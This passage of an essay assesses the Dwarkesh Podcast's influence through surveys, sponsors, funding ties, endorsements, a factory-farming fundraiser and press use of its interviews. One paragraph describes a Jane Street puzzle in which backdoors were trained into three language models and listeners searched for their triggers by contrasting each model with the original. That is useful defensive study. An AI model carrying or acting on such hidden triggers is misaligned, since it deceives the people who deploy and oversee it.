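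The label can't be the whole explanation, since people did name *The Cognitive Revolution*, which is also a long interview podcast about AI in general. The poll is modest evidence that even people close to the field don't see Patel's show as a source on AI safety in particular. It doesn't show how many of the 50 respondents listened to the show. Abramovitch conceded that his sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety, and he knew some of the people he asked.

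Abramovitch's most interesting result was that three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. He had been surprised at how few views Miles had for someone so well known. These accounts are personal recollections and may be unreliable, but they link a specific source to a change of job. Abramovitch didn't ask about Patel and reported no comparable answers about him.

### Asking engineers what they listen to

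Barr Yaron, an investor at the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, surveyed 500 people about AI engineering. In the talk version of *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025), she said respondents had picked all the podcasts and newsletters from which they "actively learn something" at least once a month. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, came first on both of the top-ten lists she showed.

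Yaron acknowledged that the result was biased, because she had run the survey in partnership with Latent Space. Its co-founder, known as Swyx, also helped organise the conference where she spoke, and many of her respondents were in the audience. She named no other podcast in the talk or in the text of the written report. The other nine appeared only in a chart, so the talk and text don't show whether Patel's show made the list or where it ranked.

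Even a high ranking wouldn't show what share of respondents listen. The survey question also favours practical programmes because it asks what people learn from. An engineer might listen to all of Patel's interviews for pleasure but learn her craft from Latent Space. The respondents also weren't mainly people who train frontier models. Half of the ten models they used most in products for customers came from OpenAI, which suggests that many were building on the labs' commercial models. Of those with at least ten years in software, 45 per cent had worked with AI for three years or less.

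Devographics' *State of AI 2025* (2025), a survey of web developers that closed that March, asked which podcasts respondents used to learn about AI. A separate question covered video creators on YouTube, Twitch and similar sites. Patel fits both categories, and a developer who watches him on YouTube might have listed him only as a video creator, so the podcast ranking alone could understate his following.

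Amplify repeated its survey in 2026 with the software companies Notion and Vercel, and collected 1,053 responses. Neither Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) nor Notion's account of the same data ranks podcasts. The two accounts also disagree in places. Notion reports that 54 per cent of respondents used open-weight models, which anyone can download, while Amplify reports 45 per cent. That gap is far bigger than any on Patel's sponsor page, so small inconsistencies there needn't imply bad faith. Neither company gives separate figures for staff at frontier labs or people in government.

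The 2026 survey asked engineers whether a lab would declare AGI within five years. Notion reports that 67 per cent of respondents agreed, 14 per cent disagreed and 19 per cent were unsure. A lab could declare AGI without having built it, so the answers are only a rough guide to when these engineers expect AGI to be built. If a future edition also asked respondents which podcasts they follow, a researcher could compare the expectations of Patel's listeners with those of other engineers, though any difference could arise because people who already expect AGI soon have more reason to seek out a podcast about it.

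## Backers, sponsors and personal ties

Advertisers' decisions are a partial check on Patel's survey figures, because advertisers lose money if they misjudge an audience, while listeners lose nothing if they describe themselves wrongly on a survey form. His earliest backers, however, were mostly betting on Patel himself, because he had hardly any audience when they paid him.

### The first grants

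Patel finished college without having applied for a job. In his 2024 progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he recalls that Anil Varanasi asked him around that time how much he would need to podcast and blog full time for six months. Varanasi, a co-founder of the networking company Meter, already listened to the show. Patel asked for $10,000, which he thought was high because he lived with his parents in Texas and had almost no expenses. A month later, Effective Ideas, a project that encouraged new blogs related to effective altruism, offered him another small grant. Patel doesn't give the amount or say where Effective Ideas got its money.

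Patel mentions no conditions on either grant, and Varanasi doesn't seem to have expected much in return. Around 2023 he told Patel, half joking, that the grant was one of his biggest regrets because it had kept Patel on "some tiny podcast" when he could have moved on to something more ambitious. Varanasi has since changed his mind, but he probably wouldn't have wanted the show to end if he had been paying for influence over the AI industry.

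Patel also had a grant from Emergent Ventures, which the economist Tyler Cowen runs at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Cowen announced it in April 2022 on his blog, Marginal Revolution. *Emergent Ventures winners, 19th cohort* (2022) gives the grant's purpose as "podcasting and general career support" and lists no amount or conditions. The same list includes a grant to Marius Hobbhahn for AI safety, but also grants to a Ukrainian shelter project, a free-speech project and a feminist think tank. Patel turned towards AI only after ChatGPT came out that November, so Cowen can't have thought he was funding a podcast about AGI timelines. The programme benefits from a winner's success mainly through its reputation.

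Emergent Ventures may matter more as a network than as a source of money. In answers published by the American Economic Association, the programme said that it deliberately doesn't advertise and that it receives recommendations almost every day, usually from earlier winners. Leopold Aschenbrenner also had a grant, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Boy Wonder Leopold Aschenbrenner Blows Up His $45 Billion Situational Awareness Hedge Fund*. He and Patel therefore had a backer in common who finds people largely by word of mouth, though that doesn't prove they met through Cowen.

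### What sponsors buy

By August 2024 Patel found advertising "quite lucrative" and was turning most sponsors away. Each ad took him about a day or more, because he negotiated the deal, wrote the script, recorded it and re-recorded it after the sponsor's comments. He wondered whether he should instead spend the time on articles for paying subscribers.

Patel kept the ads and now sells them in larger packages. A company that signs up through the Dwarkesh Podcast sponsor page buys a whole quarter of sponsorship. It gets a mid-episode ad in about nine episodes, a mention in the newsletter accompanying each one, and an in-person event that it plans with Patel. He also promises exclusivity by category, so a bank that sponsors the show won't share the quarter with another bank.

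The show notes that Patel wrote for his eight interviews between 13 March and 22 May 2026 name six sponsors.

| Sponsor | What it advertised | Interviews, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | Jobs, talks and puzzles at a trading firm | 8 |
| Cursor | AI software for writing code | 5 |
| Crusoe | Cloud computing for AI | 3 |
| Labelbox | Tests and data for AI developers | 3 |
| Mercury | Financial software for businesses | 3 |
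| Google | Gemma 4, an AI model that runs on a laptop | 1 |

Labelbox and Mercury sponsored the three interviews up to 7 April, and Cursor and Crusoe replaced them on 15 April, which fits quarterly contracts. But the packages seem looser than the sponsor page suggests, since Google appeared only once and Crusoe missed two of the five interviews after it joined. In many of the ads, Patel describes how he used a product to prepare for an interview or run the show, so the sponsors are paying for listeners' trust in him as well as their attention.

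### What the spending shows

Jane Street's spending is the most informative. Six of its eight ads that spring advertised open jobs, and it was still a sponsor on 17 September. If it bought ads by the calendar quarter, it paid for at least three quarters. The first purchase might show only that Patel's survey had impressed someone at the firm. By the third, Jane Street should have had its own evidence, because its ads send people to a web page made for Patel's listeners, where it can count how many apply.

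Even so, Jane Street's renewal is weak evidence of the share of engineers in the audience. To use hypothetical figures, if a quarter's sponsorship cost $400,000 and each good engineer hired through the show saved the firm $200,000 compared with finding one elsewhere, two hires would cover the cost. A thousand suitable listeners might easily supply those two, and they would make up only 0.2% of an audience of 500,000. Jane Street may also have renewed partly to keep a rival trading firm from taking its place, which its contract prevents.

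The sponsor page lists no prices, and Jane Street's ads don't mention any hires. The nearest thing to a public result is the response to the firm's puzzles. For one puzzle, the firm used about 20,000 hours of computing on AI chips to train "backdoors" into three language models. Listeners had to find the inputs that triggered these hidden behaviours. Some compared each altered model with the original and exaggerated the differences until the backdoor appeared, though nobody solved all three. A listener named Shawn solved another puzzle, about a neural network, and posted a walk-through on X. People who do this for fun clearly know how language models work, and their attempts are better evidence of skill than a ticked box marked "Engineering". But Patel doesn't say how many took part.

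The other ads target much the same audience. Cursor, Crusoe and Labelbox advertise to people who write software or train models, and Mercury to people who run companies. None of the six sponsors pitched anything to officials, despite the sponsor page's claim about leaders in government. That is only weak evidence that few officials listen, since governments rarely choose suppliers from podcast ads. The spending also isn't evidence of what listeners believe about AI.

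### Sponsors inside the AI industry

Some sponsors would gain if listeners came to expect AGI sooner. Google and Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok Bot is a recent sponsor, both train frontier models, and frontier labs find it easier to recruit and raise money when people think AGI is close. Crusoe, another sponsor, rents out the computing power that labs need. Google has sponsored the podcast more than once. Older show notes reposted by the Chinese podcast app Xiaoyuzhou FM include ads for Google's Gemini models and for Scale, which supplies data to AI developers. Musk and Google's Demis Hassabis have both been guests.

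The labs' ads have been about everyday tasks rather than AGI. In an August 2026 episode, Patel described using Grok Bot to look for an editor, and in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he described how it matches his notes on a rough cut to the right moments in the interview. He has also published views that don't suit a company selling AI, including a 2025 essay on why he didn't think AGI was right around the corner. This makes it less likely that sponsors decide his conclusions, but they could still have smaller effects, such as leading him to leave out a question.

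Before interviewing Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, Patel talked to an engineer at Jane Street, one of the podcast's sponsors, about the firm's need for very fast computing. He told listeners that the conversation was "extremely helpful" preparation. Ron Minsky, who co-leads technology at Jane Street, recommended the software-testing company Antithesis to Patel and appeared in an ad for it when it sponsored the podcast.

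Jane Street has its own interest in the future of AI. In September 2026, Patel advertised a Jane Street panel in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026). The panel, to be held in San Francisco that October, was on whether AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in AI ability once AI can improve itself. According to the ad, Jane Street had hosted a debate on the same question in 2011 between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. The panellists for October were Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla. Greenblatt had been Patel's guest in August, and Kokotajlo and Erdil appeared together on the podcast in November.

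Few people study the question full time, and anyone organising a panel on it would probably invite some of the same ones, so this overlap needn't mean that the sponsor picks the podcast's guests. But a listener might hear Greenblatt on the podcast and again at Jane Street's event, and later remember that he persuaded her but not where she heard him.

### Investments and friendships

Patel put his own money into at least one guest's company at an early stage. His notes for both of Pope's lectures, on 29 April and 22 May 2026, disclose that he is an angel investor in MatX, which Pope heads. The lectures explain how labs train and run large models and how chips work, and they also introduce Pope to engineers who might join MatX or buy from it.

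Two weeks before the first of them, Patel interviewed Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which dominates the market MatX is trying to enter. Patel asked about competition from Google's chips and about Nvidia's hold on scarce supplies. His notes for that interview don't mention MatX. These were obvious questions for any interviewer, so there is no reason to think the investment prompted them. But a listener who heard only the Huang episode would have had less information to judge by.

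Patel's friendships are easier to document than the investments. Benjamin Wallace's New York Times profile publicized his ties to the industry in April 2026, but Patel had mentioned several of them long before. When he introduced Aschenbrenner on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, Patel called him "my friend" and told listeners that Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm with money from Patrick and John Collison, Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman, an early guest on the show. In an update that August, Patel also named the AI researchers Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas as friends.

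Fortune (2025) describes Douglas, by then a researcher at Anthropic, as a friend of Aschenbrenner's too. Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, has a stake in Anthropic. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that the fund kept this stake after falling AI stocks and demands from its lenders forced it to sell nearly all its public shares in 2026. The fund held $45 billion at its peak. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that it lost 65 per cent after fees in the third quarter. In the letter, Aschenbrenner still backed Anthropic and predicted that Nvidia would lose its protection from competitors.

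Patel has one friend who works at Anthropic and another who invests in it, and he has interviewed its chief executive. Some of the people he talks to most freely would therefore profit if others came to share their view of AI, though this doesn't prove that he goes easy on the company.

The fund also lets Aschenbrenner persuade people independently of Patel. Douglas described it to Fortune as a "theory of change", a way to earn a credible voice in finance. An investor who now expects superintelligence in 2028 could have got the idea from one of the fund's letters without ever hearing the podcast.

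### Agreement that may come before the show

Fortune also quotes a governance expert who considered Aschenbrenner's ideas already "common wisdom" among insiders. If that is right, many people at the labs would already have held the views he expressed in his 2024 interview, so their agreement with it would not be evidence that it changed their minds.

Agreement of this kind could make a survey's results very misleading. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 AI engineers, 400 in Patel's social circle and 600 outside it. In the circle, 90 per cent listen to the show and 80 per cent expect AGI soon, because their friends do. Outside it, 20 per cent listen and 20 per cent expect AGI soon. Within each group, listeners and non-listeners are equally likely to expect AGI soon.

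| Engineers | Listeners | Listeners who expect AGI soon | Non-listeners | Non-listeners who expect AGI soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the circle | 360 | 288 (80%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Outside it | 120 | 24 (20%) | 480 | 96 (20%) |
| All | 480 | 312 (65%) | 520 | 128 (25%) |

A survey of all 1,000 would show that listeners were more than two and a half times as likely as non-listeners to expect AGI soon. A researcher could remove the illusion by comparing listeners with non-listeners within each group. But such a circle has no membership list, and people belong to it to different degrees. If nearly everyone in it listens, there are also few non-listeners to compare them with.

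Engineers outside the circle would therefore be better test cases of the podcast's influence. If an engineer in another city, with no friends at a frontier lab, changed her estimate after an interview and repeated an argument from it, she would be less likely to have heard the argument socially.

Members of the circle don't all agree, which limits how much their ties can explain. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) wrote that he had expected a debate when Kokotajlo and Erdil came on the podcast in November 2026, but that they agreed more than he had thought they would. Even so, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent.

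Patel has also disagreed with the people around him. In the 2024 update, about two months after the interview with Aschenbrenner about a race with China, he wrote that he had "no idea what's actually happening there", and doubted that AI researchers did either. He objected to talk of China as a single machine that could pour unlimited money into superintelligence. He pointed out that Americans would find it naive if someone announced that "America" was going to build a trillion-dollar computing cluster without saying who would pay. He planned a trip to China that November to find out more.

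### The charge of insularity

Critics have mostly called the whole AI scene insular and included Patel in it. Kyle Paoletta, for example, grouped the show with podcasts made by and for insiders. Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, who likes the show, made a gentler remark about a community talking to itself.

In November 2026, after Patel published an essay explaining why he expected superintelligence by 2030, a reader named Jim made a related complaint to him directly. Jim asked whether Patel had "a real job" in which he used AI all day. Jim had such a job, and wrote that what he saw at work was nothing like what Patel described. His complaint was about experience, but it also bears on Patel's friendships, because someone whose friends build AI may see its best results long before he sees it fail in an ordinary office.

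In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) had his general manager, Max Farrens, read out Jim's comment. Patel answered that he did use AI every day, and that whether he had a real job was "debatable". He also pointed out that for a year and a half he had been one of the main people arguing that models are held back at work because they can't learn as people do. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks he merely repeats the labs' optimism, but a weaker one to Jim, who was asking what Patel had seen for himself.

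Patel has also looked for guests beyond his friends. He found Sarah Paine by asking on Twitter whom he should interview about the Second World War. In January 2026 he advertised for scouts to help him find guests, at $100 an hour. He wanted people in biology, history, economics, mathematics, physics, AI and hardware, and suggested that a graduate student or postdoc might be ideal. The scouts could greatly widen the range of subjects without changing whom he talks to about AI. He gathered three of "the most insightful AI researchers I know" that September to find out what was happening at the frontier of AI.

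### The case for closeness

Patel thinks his friendships make the interviews better. He said his episode with Bricken and Douglas succeeded partly because they "are good friends". He also thought listeners wanted to hear the conversation the three of them would have had over dinner, without pauses to explain each term. At least one reader disagreed, commenting that he liked the explanations and had no time to look things up.

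Friends also help him prepare. In 2024 three of them were tutoring him in economics, computer hardware and physics, and choosing papers for him to read. A stranger with a list of questions from a press office couldn't easily have made the Bricken and Douglas episode, because he wouldn't have known which answers to pursue. Bricken and Douglas might also have been more guarded with a stranger.

But the podcast can sometimes provide technical detail without inside information. In his first lecture, Pope used a few equations and the labs' published prices to work out a surprising amount about how they run their models. This required Patel to find a guest with the right expertise and to know enough himself to follow the argument.

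If closeness does produce franker interviews, it probably matters most to people outside the circle. A researcher at Anthropic can ask Douglas directly what he thinks, and may learn nothing new from the podcast. An investor in London or a congressional aide can't, and the interview may be the first time she hears how people at the labs talk among themselves. The show's ties to the labs could therefore make it more likely to change outsiders' beliefs, even though they make it hard to tell whether the show has shaped the beliefs of lab staff.

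## What technology executives, lab staff and investors say and do

In April 2026, Patel's sponsor page quoted compliments from seven well-known people: Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella, Jeff Bezos, Nat Friedman, Tyler Cowen, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, and Patrick Collison, who co-founded and runs the payments company Stripe. Patel doesn't date their remarks, but older copies of his web pages show that five were on a Dwarkesh Podcast contact page by July 2024 and that Schulman's was online by that December. Nadella's was online by April 2026.

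| Endorser | Remark | Online by | Known connection with the show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | "Big fan of your podcast" | July 2024 | Guest in April 2024 and April 2025 |
| Jeff Bezos | "You're thoughtful and thought-provoking" | July 2024 | None |
| Patrick Collison | "I'm a big fan of Dwarkesh's podcast" | July 2024 | Guest in February 2024; Stripe has been a sponsor |
| Nat Friedman | "at least two sigma above SF mean" | July 2024 | Early guest |
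| Tyler Cowen | "one of the very best interviewers around" | July 2024 | Guest; awarded Patel a grant |
| John Schulman | "I'm a big fan" | December 2024 | Guest, including in September 2026 |
| Satya Nadella | "I'm a big listener" | April 2026 | Guest, including in November 2025 |

Only Nadella says he listens a lot. Zuckerberg, Collison and Schulman call themselves fans, and Cowen praises Patel's skill. Bezos doesn't mention the podcast, so he may have been thanking Patel for an essay. Friedman jokes that Patel's "milieu" is two sigma, or standard deviations, above the San Francisco average, which would put it in roughly the top 2 per cent of the city. He seems to be praising the company Patel keeps as much as the interviews.

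At least six of the seven have been guests, and some have closer ties. The Dwarkesh Podcast feed lists an interview with Collison on 21 February 2024, and the notes for another episode include an advertisement for Stripe. Their compliments are therefore not independent opinions from seven strangers, but the ties don't make them insincere. A chief executive who already likes a show is more likely to agree to appear on it, so their admiration may explain why they became guests.

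Two more executives, who had both paid Patel for advertising, praise him lower down the page. James Evans, who ran the software company CommandBar, credited him with "probably the highest signal to noise in AI and tech generally". Alberto Rizzoli of V7 Labs called him responsive and "picky on endorsements".

### A list with no denominator

Patel also changes the people he cites. In July 2024 he quoted Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who had praised his "deeply researched interviews with obscure intellectuals". By December the Dwarkesh Podcast sponsor page listed Schulman and the economics blogger Noah Smith, but not Gwern. By April 2026 Nadella had replaced Smith. Zuckerberg was last in July 2024 and first on both later lists.

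Some of the changes may mean little, because the July list was on a page with a different purpose. Any business would also put Nadella in its advertising if it could. But the list has shifted from writers towards people who run large technology companies, and a reader who sees only the latest version might take this for a change in the audience.

The list can't show how common such praise is. If 200 technology executives had an opinion of the show, Patel could fill the seven places whether seven of them liked it or 190 did. A researcher could get a fairer count by starting with names that somebody else had picked, such as the heads of the fifty largest AI companies, and checking how many had ever mentioned the show without being on it or selling anything through it.

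Even an executive who does listen to the podcast may have many other sources. When Nadella recorded a joint episode with two other AI podcasts, No Priors and Latent Space, in June 2026, Latent Space wrote that it had "informally heard" he had listened to its show for a couple of years. If both accounts are right, Nadella listens to at least two shows on which AI researchers explain their work. Crediting Patel with one of Nadella's opinions would require ruling out the influence of Latent Space and of everyone at Microsoft who briefs him.

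Following Patel on X is even weaker evidence that a lab researcher pays attention to him or agrees with him. She may have followed him years ago, may rarely see his posts, or may follow him because she thinks he is wrong.

None of the seven endorsers names an episode, or says that one changed a forecast, a research plan or an investment. The evidence would be much stronger if a researcher wrote that one of Patel's interviews had moved her predicted date for AGI by three years, just as three people have credited Robert Miles's videos with bringing them into AI safety. Some of Patel's listeners may well have been influenced in this way, but most of them would probably tell a friend rather than a reporter. Reporters have, however, documented one episode, about farm animals, that led listeners to act.

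### The factory-farming fundraiser

In August 2025 Patel interviewed Lewis Bollard, who led work on farm animal welfare at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. They discussed how little money goes to the cause and how much each dollar might therefore achieve. Patel offered to match up to $250,000 of listeners' donations to FarmKind, a platform that passes money to charities working against factory farming.

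Listeners claimed the whole match within two days. According to Green Queen's *How A Viral Podcast Helped Raise Millions*, Collison then put up another $250,000. Other donors, including Seemay Chou of Arcadia Science, Jed McCaleb of the Stellar Development Foundation and XN founder Gaurav Kapadia, added a combined $500,000. The campaign reached $2 million in 11 days. That is a little under 1 per cent of the $260 million the movement against factory farming spent worldwide the previous year.

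This is much better evidence of an effect than any compliment. Donors had to enter the code "dwarkesh" before 1 September to have their money matched, according to FarmKind's *Dwarkesh Podcast fundraiser*, so the organisers could see which donations came through the show. FarmKind's total since its launch was about $2.4 million, which apparently included the campaign. If so, it had raised roughly $400,000 before Patel's episode and five times that in the 11 days after it.

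Hundreds of people gave to farmed animals for the first time, so the donations did not come only from regular donors taking advantage of a match. Some of the new donors may have given less to other charities as a result, but FarmKind is very unlikely to have received similar donations in August without the podcast.

The campaign also shows that a few listeners can raise a lot of money. If the $2 million includes the matching funds, as seems likely, about half of it came from Patel and a handful of rich donors. Patel evidently expected to have such people in his audience, since he asked on the episode's page that anyone thinking of giving $50,000 or more write to Bollard's team directly. Gifts made that way may not appear in FarmKind's total.

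Fore (2026) reported in the Fortune article *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million* that Patel's campaign had eventually raised $2.3 million and that repeat donors had since added $200,000. The $40 million in the headline is Bollard's estimate of what donors tied to the AI industry had given to farm animals in 2026, the year after the campaign. The only later money that Fore traces to FarmKind's campaign is the $200,000 in repeat gifts, which is 0.5 per cent of that estimate.

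The podcast may still have had some part in the rest. Fore writes that much of the momentum goes back to the interview, and that Patel and Bollard began holding informal dinners at AI companies, including OpenAI, to talk to employees about factory farming. The dinners might have mattered more than the episode. Bollard, who has led this work for a decade, could also have won over some donors without Patel's help. As their companies moved towards going public, many AI employees came to expect fortunes, which would have increased giving to all sorts of causes. Forty million-dollar cheques would account for the whole sum, and Bollard said that young donors from AI were willing to sign cheques of that size.

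Collison's $250,000 gift is stronger evidence of his regard for the show than his compliment, although he may already have cared about the cause. The campaign also shows that some of Patel's listeners are rich and that many trust him enough to give money when he asks.

The donations don't show what the donors believe about AI. A donor could expect AGI in 2028 or in 2060 and have the same reasons to want hens out of cages. The donors may not have changed their minds about animals either. Aidan Alexander, a co-founder of FarmKind, told Green Queen that Patel had known the cause was important but that it had "dropped off his radar for a while". If many listeners were in the same position, the episode reminded them of something they already believed and gave them an easy way to act on it before a deadline.

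Some of this trust probably carries over to other subjects, but lab staff should be hardest to persuade about AI. An engineer who trains models may never have thought about how farmers house pigs, so an hour listening to Bollard could supply most of what she knows about it. She would weigh an hour with another AI researcher against what she has learned from her own work and her colleagues.

### Michael Burry and the Nadella interview

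In January 2026 the newsletter platform Substack brought Patel together with Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 financial crash, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who heads its policy work, in a shared document. Patrick McKenzie, a writer who used to work at Stripe, moderated. In their discussion, *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Burry cites Patel's interview with Nadella three times.

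Burry first praises the moment in the interview when Nadella acknowledged that the big software companies have become hardware companies, which must keep spending heavily on equipment. He cites the interview again to explain why he watches return on invested capital, a company's profit as a share of the money tied up in the business. Nadella had told Patel he was looking to software to keep this return up during the spending on AI. Burry doesn't see how software would do that, and thinks even Nadella made it sound like "only a hope".

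The third citation is about depreciation, which means spreading the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. If a company spends $10 billion on chips and expects them to last five years, it records a cost of $2 billion a year. If better chips make them obsolete after two years, the company still has $6 billion of the cost to record. Nadella said in the interview that he had slowed some building because he didn't want to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation of chips. Burry called this "a bit of a smoking-gun statement", because he suspects that the industry is overstating how long its equipment will last.

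The podcast gave Burry, a well-known investor, material that he considered important. He used facts about Microsoft from one of its guests to argue that companies are spending too much on AI, a conclusion most of Patel's guests from the labs would not draw. He didn't adopt anyone's AGI timeline, including Patel's estimate of roughly 5 to 15 years, and he said elsewhere in his exchange with Patel that catastrophic risks from AGI didn't worry him much.

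Burry expressed something close to a belief that the United States is in a race with China. Asked what he would tell senior policymakers, he proposed spending a trillion dollars on small nuclear reactors and a new electricity grid, and called this the only hope of having enough power to keep up with China. He did not credit the idea to Patel or any guest.

Burry also had a reason to be courteous, because he was writing in the same document as the man whose interview he cited. A reference in a private letter to his clients would be better evidence that he relies on the show. Still, he didn't need to mention the interview three times to be polite, and each mention supports a step in his argument.

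Other investors' citations would also need to be separated into those that use the podcast for information and those that adopt a guest's forecast. A fund manager who quotes Nadella on depreciation is using Patel as a reporter, while one who buys shares in power companies because a guest expects AGI in 2028 has adopted a forecast. Only the second kind of citation is relevant to beliefs about AI timelines. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts superintelligence in 2028 in his investor letter, but this isn't evidence that he got the idea from the podcast, because he had already made similar forecasts there as a guest in 2024.

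An investor who relied on Patel's own AGI forecast in January 2026 would have held a badly outdated view by the end of the year. Counted from that January, his range for AGI was about 2031 to 2041. By November, he was explaining why he expected superintelligence, a higher bar, by 2030.

### Arguing with the host

Neither Burry nor Clark treated Patel as an authority. When Burry argued that AI must compete for a fixed amount of spending on software, Patel asked whether this was the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken assumption that the amount of work is fixed. Burry answered that new markets do appear, but more slowly than "acutely incentivized futurists" believe. Patel then asked why return on capital should matter more than size, since the big technology companies could now hope to earn money from the whole labour market, not just advertising. Burry cited WorldCom, which grew by buying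 other companies with borrowed money and failed when the purchases didn't earn enough to cover the debt.

Burry told a story about two department stores across the street from each other. When one put in an escalator, the other had to follow, and neither made any more money. Patel said that if AI turned out the same way, with large benefits but no large profits, the gains would go to customers, which sounded "great" to him. Burry agreed that only the shoppers had benefited from the escalators, but said this was the problem for an investor.

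Patel and Clark discussed whether AI tools were speeding up the labs' own engineers. Patel cited a study by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in which developers working on code they knew well got roughly 20 per cent less done with AI tools. He guessed that the effect at the labs was closer to this result than to what AI's rapid progress on self-contained coding tasks would suggest. Clark replied that Anthropic staff who used the company's Claude models at work had estimated a 50 per cent gain in productivity, which METR's study seemed to contradict. Patel pointed out that the study also gave reason to expect developers to overestimate their own gains. Clark agreed, and said Anthropic was looking at ways to measure the effect directly.

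The podcaster does not seem to have persuaded Clark to distrust his company's survey. Clark himself said that the survey and METR's study seemed to conflict, Anthropic was already thinking about better measurements, and both men were working from the same published evidence. Without the written record, somebody who saw only Anthropic's later research on the subject might easily have credited the conversation for it.

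McKenzie said he was "stealing an observation" from *The Scaling Era*, Patel's book of interview excerpts, when he pointed out that language models speak more languages than any human. This is another citation of a fact, and a reader could accept it without changing her view of when AGI will arrive.

Latent Space, the publication for AI engineers, went further and contradicted Patel in the title of an episode released on 30 September 2026, "Why Dwarkesh is Wrong about Computer Use". Computer use here means an AI operating ordinary software as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The episode's notes open by praising Patel's "incredible blogs and episodes" on reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results.

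The title is good evidence that AI engineers know who Patel is, because Latent Space used only his first name and evidently trusted its audience to recognise it. Latent Space competes with him for guests and listeners, so it has less reason to flatter him than his own guests do. It may have put him in the title partly because a quarrel with a famous podcaster attracts listeners, but that works only if they have heard of him and care whether he is right.

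Patel had been cautious about computer use for some time. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces Patel's summary of his 2025 essay on AGI. Patel wrote that his timelines were slightly longer than those of many of his guests, partly because models don't keep learning as they work, and that "extended computer use may take years to sort out". He also wrote that existing systems would not transform the economy if all progress stopped. Mowshowitz called this claim "simply wrong". The essay was more than a year old when Latent Space replied to Patel, so his position may have shifted by then.

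By then the models had changed a great deal. Three weeks before the Latent Space episode, Leon Furze, a consultant who writes about AI in education, wrote in *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026) that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had mostly solved computer use. Anthropic's first version, two years earlier, had run only inside a virtual computer with a few permitted programs. Furze based his view on a few simple examples and didn't think the result was AGI. Patel's word "extended" referred to long jobs that run across many programs, which are harder.

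Engineers can settle much of this dispute themselves by testing the models, for example by giving an AI an expenses form to fill in. They can't check in the same way whether AGI will arrive by 2030, so a persuasive interview might influence them more on that question than on what today's models can do.

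## Where journalists and researchers cite the show

Some writers cite the podcast to report a guest's news, which shows only that they judged the remarks newsworthy. Others use a guest's remarks as evidence for their own arguments, as Michael Burry did with Patel's interview with Nadella. These writers find the remarks useful, but may have reached their conclusions long before. Still others respond to Patel's own views, which shows that they consider his opinion worth answering, even if they think he's wrong.

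Patel's interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang was used in all three ways within two days of its release on 15 April 2026. In *Jensen Huang* (2026), the two men disagreed about whether Nvidia can hold off rival AI chips, especially Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They argued more heatedly, for about 37 minutes, over whether the United States should let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China.

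Patel's question about TPUs came partly from friends who are AI researchers. They had told him that AI mostly repeats one predictable operation, multiplying grids of numbers, and that a TPU doesn't have to give up space for the features that make Nvidia's chips flexible. Huang answered that researchers keep inventing new methods and need a chip they can program freely to try them.

### How the news travelled

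Bloomberg reported the interview on 16 April, in a story that the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *Nvidia's Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue* (2026). The story led with Huang's call for American and Chinese AI researchers to agree on what not to use AI for. Anthropic had just built Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company had released it only to selected companies and officials. Bloomberg named the podcast but not Patel, and didn't mention that he had spent over half an hour arguing against Huang. The words "when asked" were its only reference to his side of the conversation.

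Other outlets reported less of the interview. Singh (2026), in *Jensen Huang calls for China-US dialogue on AI after Mythos launch*, summarized it in three sentences for the Indian news app Inshorts, without mentioning a podcast, and referred readers to another website for more. NDTV's *'Lunacy': Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea'* presented the story as a quarrel between two chief executives. Amodei had compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Huang told Patel that the comparison was lunacy. Jinju Hong, of the Korean site Digital Today, credited Business Insider and "a recent podcast", and quoted Huang as saying "madness", probably because the word had been translated into Korean and back into English.

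These reports brought Huang's remarks to many people who had never heard of Patel, and some of the reports would not turn up in a search for Patel's name. But they are better evidence of Huang's importance than of the podcast's, because Bloomberg would probably have reported the same remarks if he had made them at a conference.

### What commentators did with it

Huang argued in the interview that China could build a model like Mythos without Nvidia's best chips, saying that Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary computing power. Two days after the interview appeared, Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, used the remark against Huang in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic* (Kantrowitz, 2026). He reasoned that if Anthropic can build a leading model on mundane hardware, perhaps other labs don't need Nvidia either. He admitted that Anthropic was struggling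 to meet demand with the chips it had, which weakens his argument.

Kantrowitz also thought Huang evaded the question every time Patel asked whether more powerful chips might help China carry out cyberattacks. He called the interview "something of a Rorschach test", in which some people in the industry saw a man bravely defending his company against a needlessly hostile interviewer and others saw him lose his temper over standard questions. If he is right, many viewers probably finished the interview with the same opinion of Nvidia they had before it.

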